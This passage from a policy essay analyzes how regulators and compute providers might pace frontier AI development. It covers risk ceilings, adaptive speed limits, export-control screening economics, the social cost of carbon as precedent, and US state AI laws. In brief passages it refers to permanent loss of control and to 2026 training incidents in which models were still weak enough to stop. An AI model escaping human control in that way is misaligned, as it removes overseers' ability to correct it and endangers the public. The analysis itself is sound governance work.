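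The AI Futures Project expects the risk ceiling to work better than fixed compute shares, because fixed shares add most of their time early, when AI is less dangerous and less able to help with safety work. In Gan's example, extra time is more useful early because knowledge gained then protects every later model. The project may still be right. If safety research speeds up as compute grows, the ceiling lowers the risk by 74 points and fixed shares lower it by 71. If research on the strongest models is three times as productive and half of early knowledge fades, the best time for a year's pause moves from the start to month 9. But pausing at month 9 instead of at the start gains only 3 points, and a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

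How a company complies matters more than the ceiling. At the fitted productivity, a company can meet the same ceiling by learning first, with a 2 percent risk, or by braking at the last moment, with a 65 percent risk.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a planner who maximizes expected welfare and, unlike Gan's regulator, learns over time. The planner faces a new technology that could spread through every sector of the economy and may turn out to have very harmful uses. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident the planner becomes that the technology is safe. If the planner initially puts the chance that the technology is dangerous at 50 percent, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year, ten years without a disaster lower that estimate to 27 percent.

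In a simplified version, where the two technologies suit a sector equally well, the sector should adopt the new one when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

Here N and O are the output of the new and old technologies, and G and g are their growth rates. ρ is the discount rate, μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the disaster rate if it is dangerous, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back after a disaster, and δ is the damage relative to N. The left side is this year's gain. The right side is the yearly chance of getting stuck after a disaster, multiplied by the loss that would follow.

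In a hypothetical example, the new technology produces 50 percent more than the old one, damage is twice its output, η is one half and λ is 10 percent. The discount rate is 5 percent and the old technology grows at 1 percent a year. If the new one grows at 3 percent, the sector should wait until μ falls to 10 percent. If it grows at 4 percent, the sector should wait until μ is below 6 percent. The sector should wait longer when growth is faster because the damage grows along with the technology, and because a short delay barely reduces a large future gain. Early on, faster growth can have the opposite effect, since it also widens the technology's advantage sooner. The model only works if the discount rate is above the growth rate, so it can't be used with the 10 percent growth in Jones's model at ordinary discount rates.

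Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops that assumption and reaches the opposite recommendation. If regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, faster adoption reveals them sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when society can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists harms of this kind, including misinformation, disruption to schools and job losses.

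Gans is probably right about those harms. His argument fails for a permanent loss of control, because the regulator could no longer respond by the time real use revealed it. The training incidents of 2026 were between these extremes. The labs learned a lot from them with little harm, but only because the models were still weak enough to stop. A regulator might therefore let AI spread quickly through schools and offices while limiting how fast labs build more capable models.

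*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a regulator faces a company that knows at least as much as the regulator does, but cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success. Nobody can undo an expansion of the technology. The regulator's best rule is an adaptive speed limit, a maximum scale for each period that it revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would expand the technology itself, using only what it knows. It then forbids the company to go faster and charges it nothing for going slower.

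Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case across everything the company might know or want. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than its own plan. If the company has private reasons to go slower, its caution also helps society by keeping open the option of stopping. When the number of possible scales is finite, the rule is also the only one with this worst case that the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway.

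The guarantee holds when the regulator is ignorant about the company, but the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous and a value for each outcome. Gan instead protects against uncertainty about the technology by planning for the worst-case productivity of safety research, but he assumes that the company obeys and that the regulator knows the underlying hazards. A real regulator is ignorant about both the company and the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo also study a single company, so their result doesn't cover a foreign rival that ignores the limit.

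### What the regulator has to see

| Rule | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|
| Pause | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum compute shares | How much compute each company has and what it does |
| Lag on research models | Which model helped with each piece of AI research |
| Risk ceiling | The hazard itself |

Compute is the easiest of these to check. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can verify the amount and allocation of compute now or will be able to soon. They would still have trouble telling safety research from capability research, since much of the work is both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies may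 keep their best methods out of published experiments, which makes the safety work less relevant to their real systems. The project suggests starting with a safety share of 5 percent and raising it once the arrangement works.

A regulator also needs enough staff to enforce its rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

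Nobody can measure the monthly risk of a catastrophe the way an inspector measures compute, and a record without catastrophes gives little information about it. If three companies each run a constant 1 percent risk every month, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is about 70 percent. If each runs a 5 percent risk, the chance is still about 16 percent. Telling 1 percent from 0.1 percent with reasonable confidence would take more than eight years without a catastrophe, and the AI models change every few months.

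The assessors would have to rely on judgment, and small choices about how to combine their judgments could decide whether a company may continue. Suppose three assessors estimate the monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent. The average is 1.9 percent, which exceeds a 1 percent cap, but the median is 0.5 percent, which meets it. Much of the evidence would come from the companies. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that those who know most about a technology often disagree with the regulator about how far to develop it, so they have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully. The AI Futures Project adds that companies would pressure assessors, and that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

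A regulator could still use these estimates to decide when to tighten a rule that inspectors can check. It could set minimum compute shares and raise the safety share whenever most assessors agreed that the danger had grown. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit has the same form, since it is a hard cap that changes with the evidence.

The AI Futures Project has done more work on compute since August. It testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September, then published two posts about compute in November. One calls verified disclosure of how companies divide their compute a promising first step, and the other makes a concrete proposal for pacing AI by reallocating compute.

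## What a compute provider should do: screening customers

Regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure risk, and many chips belong to companies that rent them out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that governments use these compute providers as they already use banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and block forbidden payments. Far fewer companies can support frontier AI than can run a bank, so regulators would have fewer to supervise.

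### What a provider can see and do

| Task | Can a provider do it? |
|---|---|
| Identify a large customer | Probably, with rigorous checks |
| Measure how much compute a customer uses | Yes, and it already collects much of the data for billing |
| Tell training from serving users | Probably, for large jobs |
| Check what data a model learned from, or whether anyone ran a safety test on it | Only by looking at the customer's code and data |
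| Refuse a customer or close its account | Yes, providers already do this |
| Shut down one dangerous model | Only by looking at the customer's code and data |

A provider can learn who its customers are and how much computing they use, but not much about whether they are building something safe. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove facts about a job without revealing their data. Providers could also report to the government. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have providers keep records and hand them over only when the law requires it, but report very large training runs automatically.

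A lab can weaken this oversight by splitting its work among several providers so that no provider sees the total. Some providers also have little reason to police their biggest customers. Google, for example, runs its own frontier lab and rents chips to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have made American providers identify foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the main US measures since then have been export controls:

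- In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of some advanced chips to China case by case. The conditions include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026).
- In May it told exporters that a buyer with a Chinese parent company still needs a license. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. Data centers that already held unlicensed chips could keep using them for the time being, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).
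- In November it extended the controls to rented computing power.

These measures depend on where a customer is based, not on how carefully it trains its models. Heim and colleagues had also suggested that providers withhold compute from a large training run until the lab proved it had notified the government.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, largely closes that route.

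Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license, even for chips it already had. Data centers that already serve them have until February 17, 2027, to get one. The Commerce Department decides applications case by case.

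Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 has about 16,000 units, so roughly 750 of them would reach the threshold. That is low for frontier AI, which uses tens of thousands of chips. Linked data centers count together, but a customer might stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. This would work better for running models than for training a large one, because training needs fast links between the chips.

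EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) notes that the U.S. rule exempts access used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see online, if the parties meet reporting requirements. A provider would find this exemption hard to police because, without seeing the customer's code, it can't be sure that a cluster used to rank videos isn't also training a language model.

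The rule also requires a license for nearly all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian operator may therefore have to wait for chips that a nearby American competitor can import without a license.

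Existing data centers that miss the February deadline face "future export restrictions". Commerce may put companies involved in evasion on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, and may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows civil penalties of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Willful violations can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. For a provider that needs new chips every year, losing its supply could easily cost more than a fine.

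A provider can't protect itself by avoiding questions about its customers. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. The new rule also requires data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

### Is screening worth the money?

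In a hypothetical example, a contract earns a provider $10 million. Two percent of similar customers are prohibited, and serving one carries a 30 percent chance of a $300 million penalty. That amount would be the maximum civil penalty for a $150 million transaction under the limit of twice the transaction's value. Screening costs $500,000 per customer and catches 80 percent of prohibited customers.

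| Choice | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Serve without screening | 10 − 0.02 × 0.3 × 300 | $8.2 million |
| Screen, and refuse those it catches | 10 × 0.984 − 0.004 × 0.3 × 300 − 0.5 | $9.0 million |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |

Each prohibited customer that the provider catches saves it an expected penalty of $90 million and costs it a $10 million contract, for a net gain of $80 million. Screening therefore pays only if the prohibited share is above

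cost of screening / [share caught × (expected penalty − contract)] = 0.5/(0.8 × 80) ≈ 0.8 percent

Larger penalties and a higher chance of detection by the government both lower this threshold.

| Penalty | 10% chance of detection | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | never pays | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| $300 million | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| $1 billion | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the top left cell, the expected penalty is $10 million, the same amount the contract earns. A provider that cared only about money would gain nothing by refusing a customer it knew to be prohibited, so it would have no reason to pay for a check.

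Whether screening is worthwhile also depends on its accuracy. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. A provider that checked only the name on such a contract could miss the real user. If intermediaries cut the share of prohibited customers caught from 80 to 40 percent, the threshold for screening to be worthwhile doubles to 1.6 percent of customers. With 2 percent of customers prohibited, screening is no longer worthwhile if it catches fewer than 31 percent of them or wrongly rejects more than about 8 percent of legitimate customers.

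A provider can do better by treating customers differently according to their risk. Suppose it takes a quick look at each application and places 80 percent of customers in a group where only 0.25 percent are prohibited, and the rest in a group where 9 percent are. The overall prohibited share is still 2 percent. Screening everyone adds about $0.8 million per contract on average, while screening only the riskier group adds nearly $1.1 million. Refusing a whole group is the best choice only if more than about 37 percent of its customers are prohibited.

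A provider hardly needs a calculation to decide whether to screen for companies on a government list, because checking the names costs almost nothing. For example, Malaysia has advised its data centers not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed of Singapore, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Finding out who is behind a company that is not on the list costs half a million dollars.

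### Harm to people outside the contract

The provider's calculation includes the penalty but leaves out the harm to third parties. Suppose a prohibited customer would do $1 billion of expected harm, for instance by using the chips to develop hacking tools. A fine only moves money from the provider to the government, so a planner would count the harm instead of the fine. Replacing the $90 million expected penalty with $1 billion lowers the threshold for screening from 0.8 to 0.06 percent. Between those two figures, a provider saves money by skipping a check that would raise global welfare.

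The provider will act as the planner would only if the expected penalty equals the harm. If the chance of detection is 30 percent, the fine has to be $3.3 billion, which would bankrupt many providers. Better detection would allow a smaller fine.

This comparison assumes that a refused customer gives up. If the customer has a 95 percent chance of renting similar chips elsewhere, refusing it prevents only about $50 million of harm, and the planner's threshold rises to 1.3 percent. The provider's threshold stays at 0.8 percent, because the provider avoids its penalty wherever the customer goes. When refused customers can easily switch, a provider may spend more on screening than the world gains from it. A shared standard would make every provider's checks more useful, and Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

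### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

Providers choose prices as well as customers, and some give particular labs a discount. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how prices affect a race in which labs buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. If a lab spends Xₛ on safety and Xₚ on performance, its performance p and safety s are

p = B × Xₚ^β

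s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure the lab's productivity, and α and β measure how much extra compute improves its results. The most important parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A lab avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s), and its chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and every lab loses d if there is one. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause the disaster, while in another version only the winner can.

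When compute gets cheaper, labs buy more of it for both purposes. If a lab doubles both amounts, its safety changes by a factor of

2^(α − θβ)

so safety falls if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds in equilibrium for identical labs: cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is above α/β, and less likely if it is below.

For example, take two identical labs with α and β both at 0.5, A = 10, B = 1, d = 1 and a compute price of 1. Solving the equations shows that halving the price raises the chance of disaster from 10.9 to 11.6 percent if θ is 1.5, but lowers it from 26.9 to 24.5 percent if θ is 0.5. Even a large price change has a modest effect here, and its direction depends on θ, which nobody has measured for dangerous AI. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low, or even negative, where customers buy only safe products, as with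 self-driving cars. It could be much higher for a system whose dangers appear only after it becomes powerful.

A discount for one lab works differently. If it is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, and the favored lab can spend its cheap compute on safety, so the chance of disaster approaches zero. A small discount can instead intensify the race. The result for large discounts depends on the prize being fixed, because a lab that values better AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance even without serious rivals.

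A compute provider that gives the more careful lab a moderate discount could make the race more dangerous. If one lab wrongly believes that safety is extremely easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize its rival. But when the labs' beliefs differ only a little, subsidizing the rival can be the worse choice. If the labs differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, it is often better to subsidize the one that fears it less. With a comfortable lead, that lab cuts fewer corners, while its more careful rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

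Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the game numerically for many combinations of inputs, so they haven't proved that the results hold in general. In the model, each lab also chooses only once and can't leave the race. The model is most useful as a warning against assuming that expensive compute is safe or that a discount for a careful lab must help.

### Compute is not one dial

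A global welfare model might treat compute as a single quantity that the planner can raise or lower. Suppose the planner wants to remove 100 units of computing power that Chinese labs rent abroad. Providers refuse the customers who use 80 of those units but fail to identify those who use the other 20. The labs then replace 40 of the lost units by renting from providers that ignore the rule, and 16 with Chinese-made chips. Their computing power falls by 24 units instead of 100. These figures are invented, but each depends on a decision that the planner's model leaves out.

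The providers' decisions depend on what they would lose. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and that its trade minister said operators should comply with the US rule. But *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk and that investors and lenders are reassessing them. An operator with a half-empty building and a loan to repay has a strong reason not to look closely at its next customer. In the screening example, the contract might be worth $60 million to such an operator, because the business would fail without it. The prohibited share above which screening pays would then rise from 0.8 to 2.1 percent, so screening would no longer pay at a share of 2 percent.

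Governments respond as well. China has warned of countermeasures, and it could make more of its own chips. Refusing Chinese customers also changes prices for everyone else, because providers left with spare chips may offer them more cheaply to other labs. In Jensen's model this resembles a subsidy for one side of the race, and a subsidy of moderate size can make a disaster more likely. A government writing a rule for all providers needs to consider this effect on world prices, although a single provider deciding whether to accept one contract can reasonably ignore it.

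## What governments have used: the social cost of carbon and state AI laws

US agencies have used a number from world welfare models to weigh their rules since 2010, though the subject was carbon dioxide rather than AI. The economist William Nordhaus published the best-known of these models, DICE, in the early 1990s and later won a Nobel Prize for the work. Its planner chooses how much the whole world saves and how far it cuts carbon emissions in each period, in order to maximize

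sum over t of Lₜ × u(cₜ)/(1 + ρ)^t

where L is population, u(c) is the utility of consumption per person and ρ is a discount rate. Emissions warm the planet, and warming lowers output. In the 2016 version, the loss is 0.236 percent of world output times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. That makes it 2.1 percent at 3 degrees and 8.5 percent at 6.

### From a planner to a price

No agency can choose the world's emissions, but a model like DICE also produces a price that an agency can use. The social cost of carbon is the harm that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to everyone, measured in dollars:

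(welfare lost from one more ton) / (welfare gained from one more dollar of consumption)

US agencies calculate the social cost of carbon using forecast emissions rather than the best possible path of emissions. Maureen Cropper, an economist who reviewed the latest estimate by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the procedure in EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023). The analyst forecasts population, income and emissions, estimates the effect on the climate and the resulting damage, and discounts that damage to the present. The analyst then repeats the calculation with one extra ton of emissions, and the difference between the two results is the damage from that ton. An agency multiplies this figure by the number of tons its rule would prevent and compares the total with the rule's cost.

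This works because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, and because one rule is too small to change the price much. Neither is true of the pace of AI development. The value of one lab's delay depends on how its rivals respond, so a planner's model of AI doesn't give a price per month that each lab could apply to its own schedule.

### One number, many values

In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected fuel economy standards that had been set without assigning any value to cutting carbon emissions. The court said the right value was uncertain but "certainly not zero". The White House then convened a group of agencies to agree on a value. The group averaged results from DICE and two other models, and its first central value, in 2010, was $21 a ton.

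| Year | Dollars per ton | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21 | worldwide | 3% |
| 2016 | 42 | worldwide | 3% |
| 2017 | 1 to 7 | United States only | 7% and 3% |
| 2021 | 51 | worldwide | 3% |
| 2023 (EPA) | 190 | worldwide | 2% |
| 2025 | no official value | United States only, with few exceptions | – |

The first value is for a ton emitted in 2010 and the others are for a ton emitted in 2020, which does more harm. Some of the changes only reflect inflation. The $42 that the journalist Friedman reports for the Obama administration and the $51 from 2021 are the same estimate, in 2007 and 2020 dollars respectively. Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) confirms that the Biden administration's interim value only adjusted the old one for inflation.

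In 2017, President Trump disbanded the group, and agencies began to count only damage inside the United States. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, shows that this change alone lowered the value for 2020 from $50 to $7 at a 3 percent discount rate. Agencies also started using a 7 percent rate, which lowered the value to about $1, so each change divided it by roughly seven. Senator Whitehouse's office (2020) notes that the two changes together lowered the value from $45 to as little as $1 in EPA's analysis of repealing the Clean Power Plan, a set of limits on power plant emissions.

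The discount rate matters this much because most of the damage comes late. A harm of $1,000 a century from now counts as $138 today at 2 percent, $52 at 3 percent and just over $1 at 7 percent.

The discount rate also explains most of the rise to $190, the central value in EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). At a 2.5 percent rate, the 2021 estimate was $76. EPA's new estimate at that rate is $120, according to Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. Updated science and economics therefore multiplied the value by about 1.6, and lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent multiplied it by about 2.4.

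Scope depends on whose welfare counts, which physics can't settle. If a ton of emissions does $50 of damage worldwide, $7 of it to Americans, a measure that costs $20 a ton is good for the world but bad for the United States, unless other countries respond. Each ton they cut is also worth $7 to Americans, so the measure benefits the United States if it leads them to cut nearly two tons for each American one. An official who expects that much cooperation can approve the measure, as a global planner would, while counting only Americans. One who expects none will reject it, just as a single country underspends on AI safety in Jones's model.

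Trump disbanded the group again in January 2025. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, then told agencies to analyze greenhouse gas emissions only as far as the law plainly requires, to consider only domestic effects in most cases, and not to put a dollar value on the emissions. He expects the cases that still need a dollar value to be "few to none". If appeals courts have held that a law requires such a value, he tells agencies to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow a lower court's ruling in other cases.

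Federal policy does not bind the states. GAO found in 2020 that several states, including California, Minnesota and New York, had their own values for the social cost of carbon, mostly adapted from the earlier federal ones. France and the United Kingdom instead start from an emissions target and derive the price needed to meet it, so they don't have to estimate global damage from emissions. This is close to Lipsey's advice to pursue a narrower aim at the lowest cost.

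### Pindyck's objection

The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that models like DICE are nearly useless for setting policy. The modeler can choose the discount rate almost freely, and nobody knows how much warming a given amount of carbon will cause. The most serious problem is that the damage formula has little theory or data behind it at high temperatures, because no modern economy has lived through 6 degrees of warming. The chance of a catastrophe may be the main reason to cut emissions, but Pindyck thought the models were almost no help in assessing it.

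Defenders of EPA's estimate mainly reply that it is the best available. Cropper calls it the state of the art and notes that EPA adopted all the short-term improvements the National Academies recommended in 2017. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* agrees, though the institute helped build one of the models EPA used. Cost of Carbon adds that the values are probably too low because they omit many kinds of damage.

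None of this fully answers Pindyck, since the best available estimate can still be a bad one. The court's 2008 reasoning answers him better. An agency has to decide on a rule anyway, and leaving carbon out of the calculation values it at zero, a figure almost nobody defends. Pindyck himself did not think ignorance was a reason to do nothing. Clark's memo lists some of the same uncertainties, including the discount rate and the link between climate and the economy, but draws the opposite conclusion.

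The objection is stronger for AI. DICE can at least use data on how heat affects crops, health and work, but Jones had no comparable data for AI's extinction risk because there is no record of past disasters.

### Cited often, decisive rarely

Agencies used the official values in dozens of proposed and final rules. *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (Hahn and Ritz, 2015) examined every economically significant federal regulation since 2008 and found that including these values generally did not change whether the agency's preferred policy beat the status quo. This was true even for rules explicitly meant to cut emissions.

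A hypothetical rule shows how this can happen. It costs $500 million a year and prevents 10 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. If it also saves $600 million in fuel and health costs, it passes at any price of carbon, including zero. If those savings are only $300 million, it passes when carbon is worth more than $20 a ton, so it fails at $7 and passes at $51 or $190. The official value changes the result only for rules whose break-even price falls between the values in dispute, and there may be few of those.

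Hahn and Ritz compared rules with the status quo, so they could have missed cases where the social cost of carbon made a rule somewhat stricter. They also looked at published regulations, which don't include those that officials dropped early because the cost-benefit estimates were unfavorable. Their study came out long before EPA's $190 estimate, which would have made the benefits of more rules exceed their costs.

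Officials can also overrule the whole calculation. In February 2026, EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (EPA, 2026). Trump said this would save more than $1.3 trillion. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, the agency's own analysis shows that the repeal would cost more than it saves. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, defended the repeal by arguing that earlier officials had stretched the Clean Air Act beyond its purpose, which is an argument that a welfare estimate can't settle.

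### Testing plans instead of predicting

Agencies that can't agree on the inputs can use robust decision making, which suits a named decision maker better. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organization RAND described it in 2003. It starts with the plans the agency could carry out, whereas an ordinary decision analysis starts with probabilities and ends with the best plan. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures without assigning probabilities to them. The analyst then looks for the conditions that make a plan fail and revises the plan, often by adding a trigger such as "if the reservoir falls to this level, build the next project".

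The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the big dams on the Colorado River, used the method with the seven states that share the river. Their Colorado River Basin Study of 2012 combined many possible sequences of river flow with six forecasts of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs, for a total of 23,508 futures. A model simulated each one month by month to 2060. One test was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet. Under existing management it was likely to fail if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic meters.)

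The study then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, water reuse and desalination, which would start only as conditions worsened. The two that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year in futures with declining supply. A package with more environmental measures cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. No package worked in every future. The states and the bureau began developing options they were unlikely to regret, which didn't require them to agree on how dry the future would be.

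The Bureau of Reclamation used a related analysis when it had to replace the river's operating rules, which expired in 2026. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes how the bureau ran each alternative through 1,200 futures and scored it by the share in which it met a given goal. One alternative would probably let Lake Powell, the other main reservoir, drop below 3,500 feet if any ten-year drought averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The ten years to 2021 averaged 11.8 million, and an official can act on that comparison without assigning a probability to any future.

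The analysis influenced the alternatives. A public web tool let people design and test their own rules for the reservoirs. The tool played a major part in shaping one alternative and helped three federal agencies set the goals behind another.

The government chose neither. The seven states failed to agree, and in August the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) set up a ten-year framework under which officials will normally write new operating rules every two years. Arizona, California and Nevada could together lose up to 3 million of their normal 7.5 million acre-feet a year. The document attributes the choice to the drought, the record low reservoirs, the expiry of the old rules and the lack of agreement. It mentions the deep-uncertainty analysis when describing the environmental review, but cites none of the scores as a reason for the choice.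 Someone using Lempert's method would recommend frequent revision, but a government might also choose it because the states are still arguing.

The summary of the bureau's final impact statement, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), warns that in very dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilize the reservoirs. Searching for failures is a good way to find such risks, which an average over likely futures can hide.

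Gan's comparison of six rules at three levels of safety productivity is a small test of the same kind for AI. A regulator could extend it to thousands of futures and ask where each rule fails. Those futures would have to include rivals' reactions, because rivals' behavior, unlike a river's flow, can change in response to the plan.

### California after the veto

Lawmakers have approached AI differently. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than the risks of their uses, and he wanted rules based on better evidence. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap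 for Frontier AI Policy* describes the expert report that followed as the state's first important step after the veto.

Newsom had asked three academics to lead that work. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on June 17, 2025, after public comments on a draft. It takes no position on any bill, but recommends that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and that someone collect reports of harm.

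Their evidence on AI comes largely from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research by 96 experts, and from what the companies themselves had published about their models. Much of the policy argument rests on history:

- The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program disabled or slowed 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day, and many of the weaknesses behind such attacks remained as the network grew.
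- Tobacco companies had their own research showing that smoking was harmful, and spent decades casting doubt on the same findings in public.
- Oil companies made good forecasts of global warming from the 1970s on while telling the public that the science was uncertain.

The report says it draws on "modeling and simulations", which in its discussion of evidence means stress tests of how AI might behave in new situations, and forecasts like those of the oil companies. The report does not compare the total welfare effects of faster and slower AI development in either that discussion or its historical cases.

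These cases are good evidence that companies may hide what they know about a danger. We can't tell from them how much a disclosure law for AI would achieve, and Bommasani and colleagues caution that AI companies may not behave as tobacco companies did.

The argument for disclosure resembles one part of decision analysis, the value of information. Bommasani and colleagues want "evidence-generating" policy because governments must act before the science is settled and will have to act again later. They don't calculate the value of that evidence, and the report leaves open what California should do if the disclosures turn out to be alarming.

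The report probably changed California's next AI safety bill, SB 53, which at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, about three weeks after the report, its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill that September, and his office presented it as building on the report's recommendations. Wiener had also written SB 1047, so he already believed AI was dangerous. The report seems to have influenced which remedy he chose and whether the governor would sign it.

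### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely. In all three states, the main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
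| Published safety framework | yes | yes | yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Annual outside audit | no | no | yes |

The audit is the main new requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. New York and Illinois were both considering bills with annual audits when Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the Illinois law requires them. Illinois developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and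 Transparency Standards* (2026). These summaries matter because labs may keep their most capable models in-house for months before releasing them.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because the big developers will offer their models in all three states. A state can therefore impose something close to a common rule on American labs, but it has much less power over a foreign lab that doesn't do business in that state.

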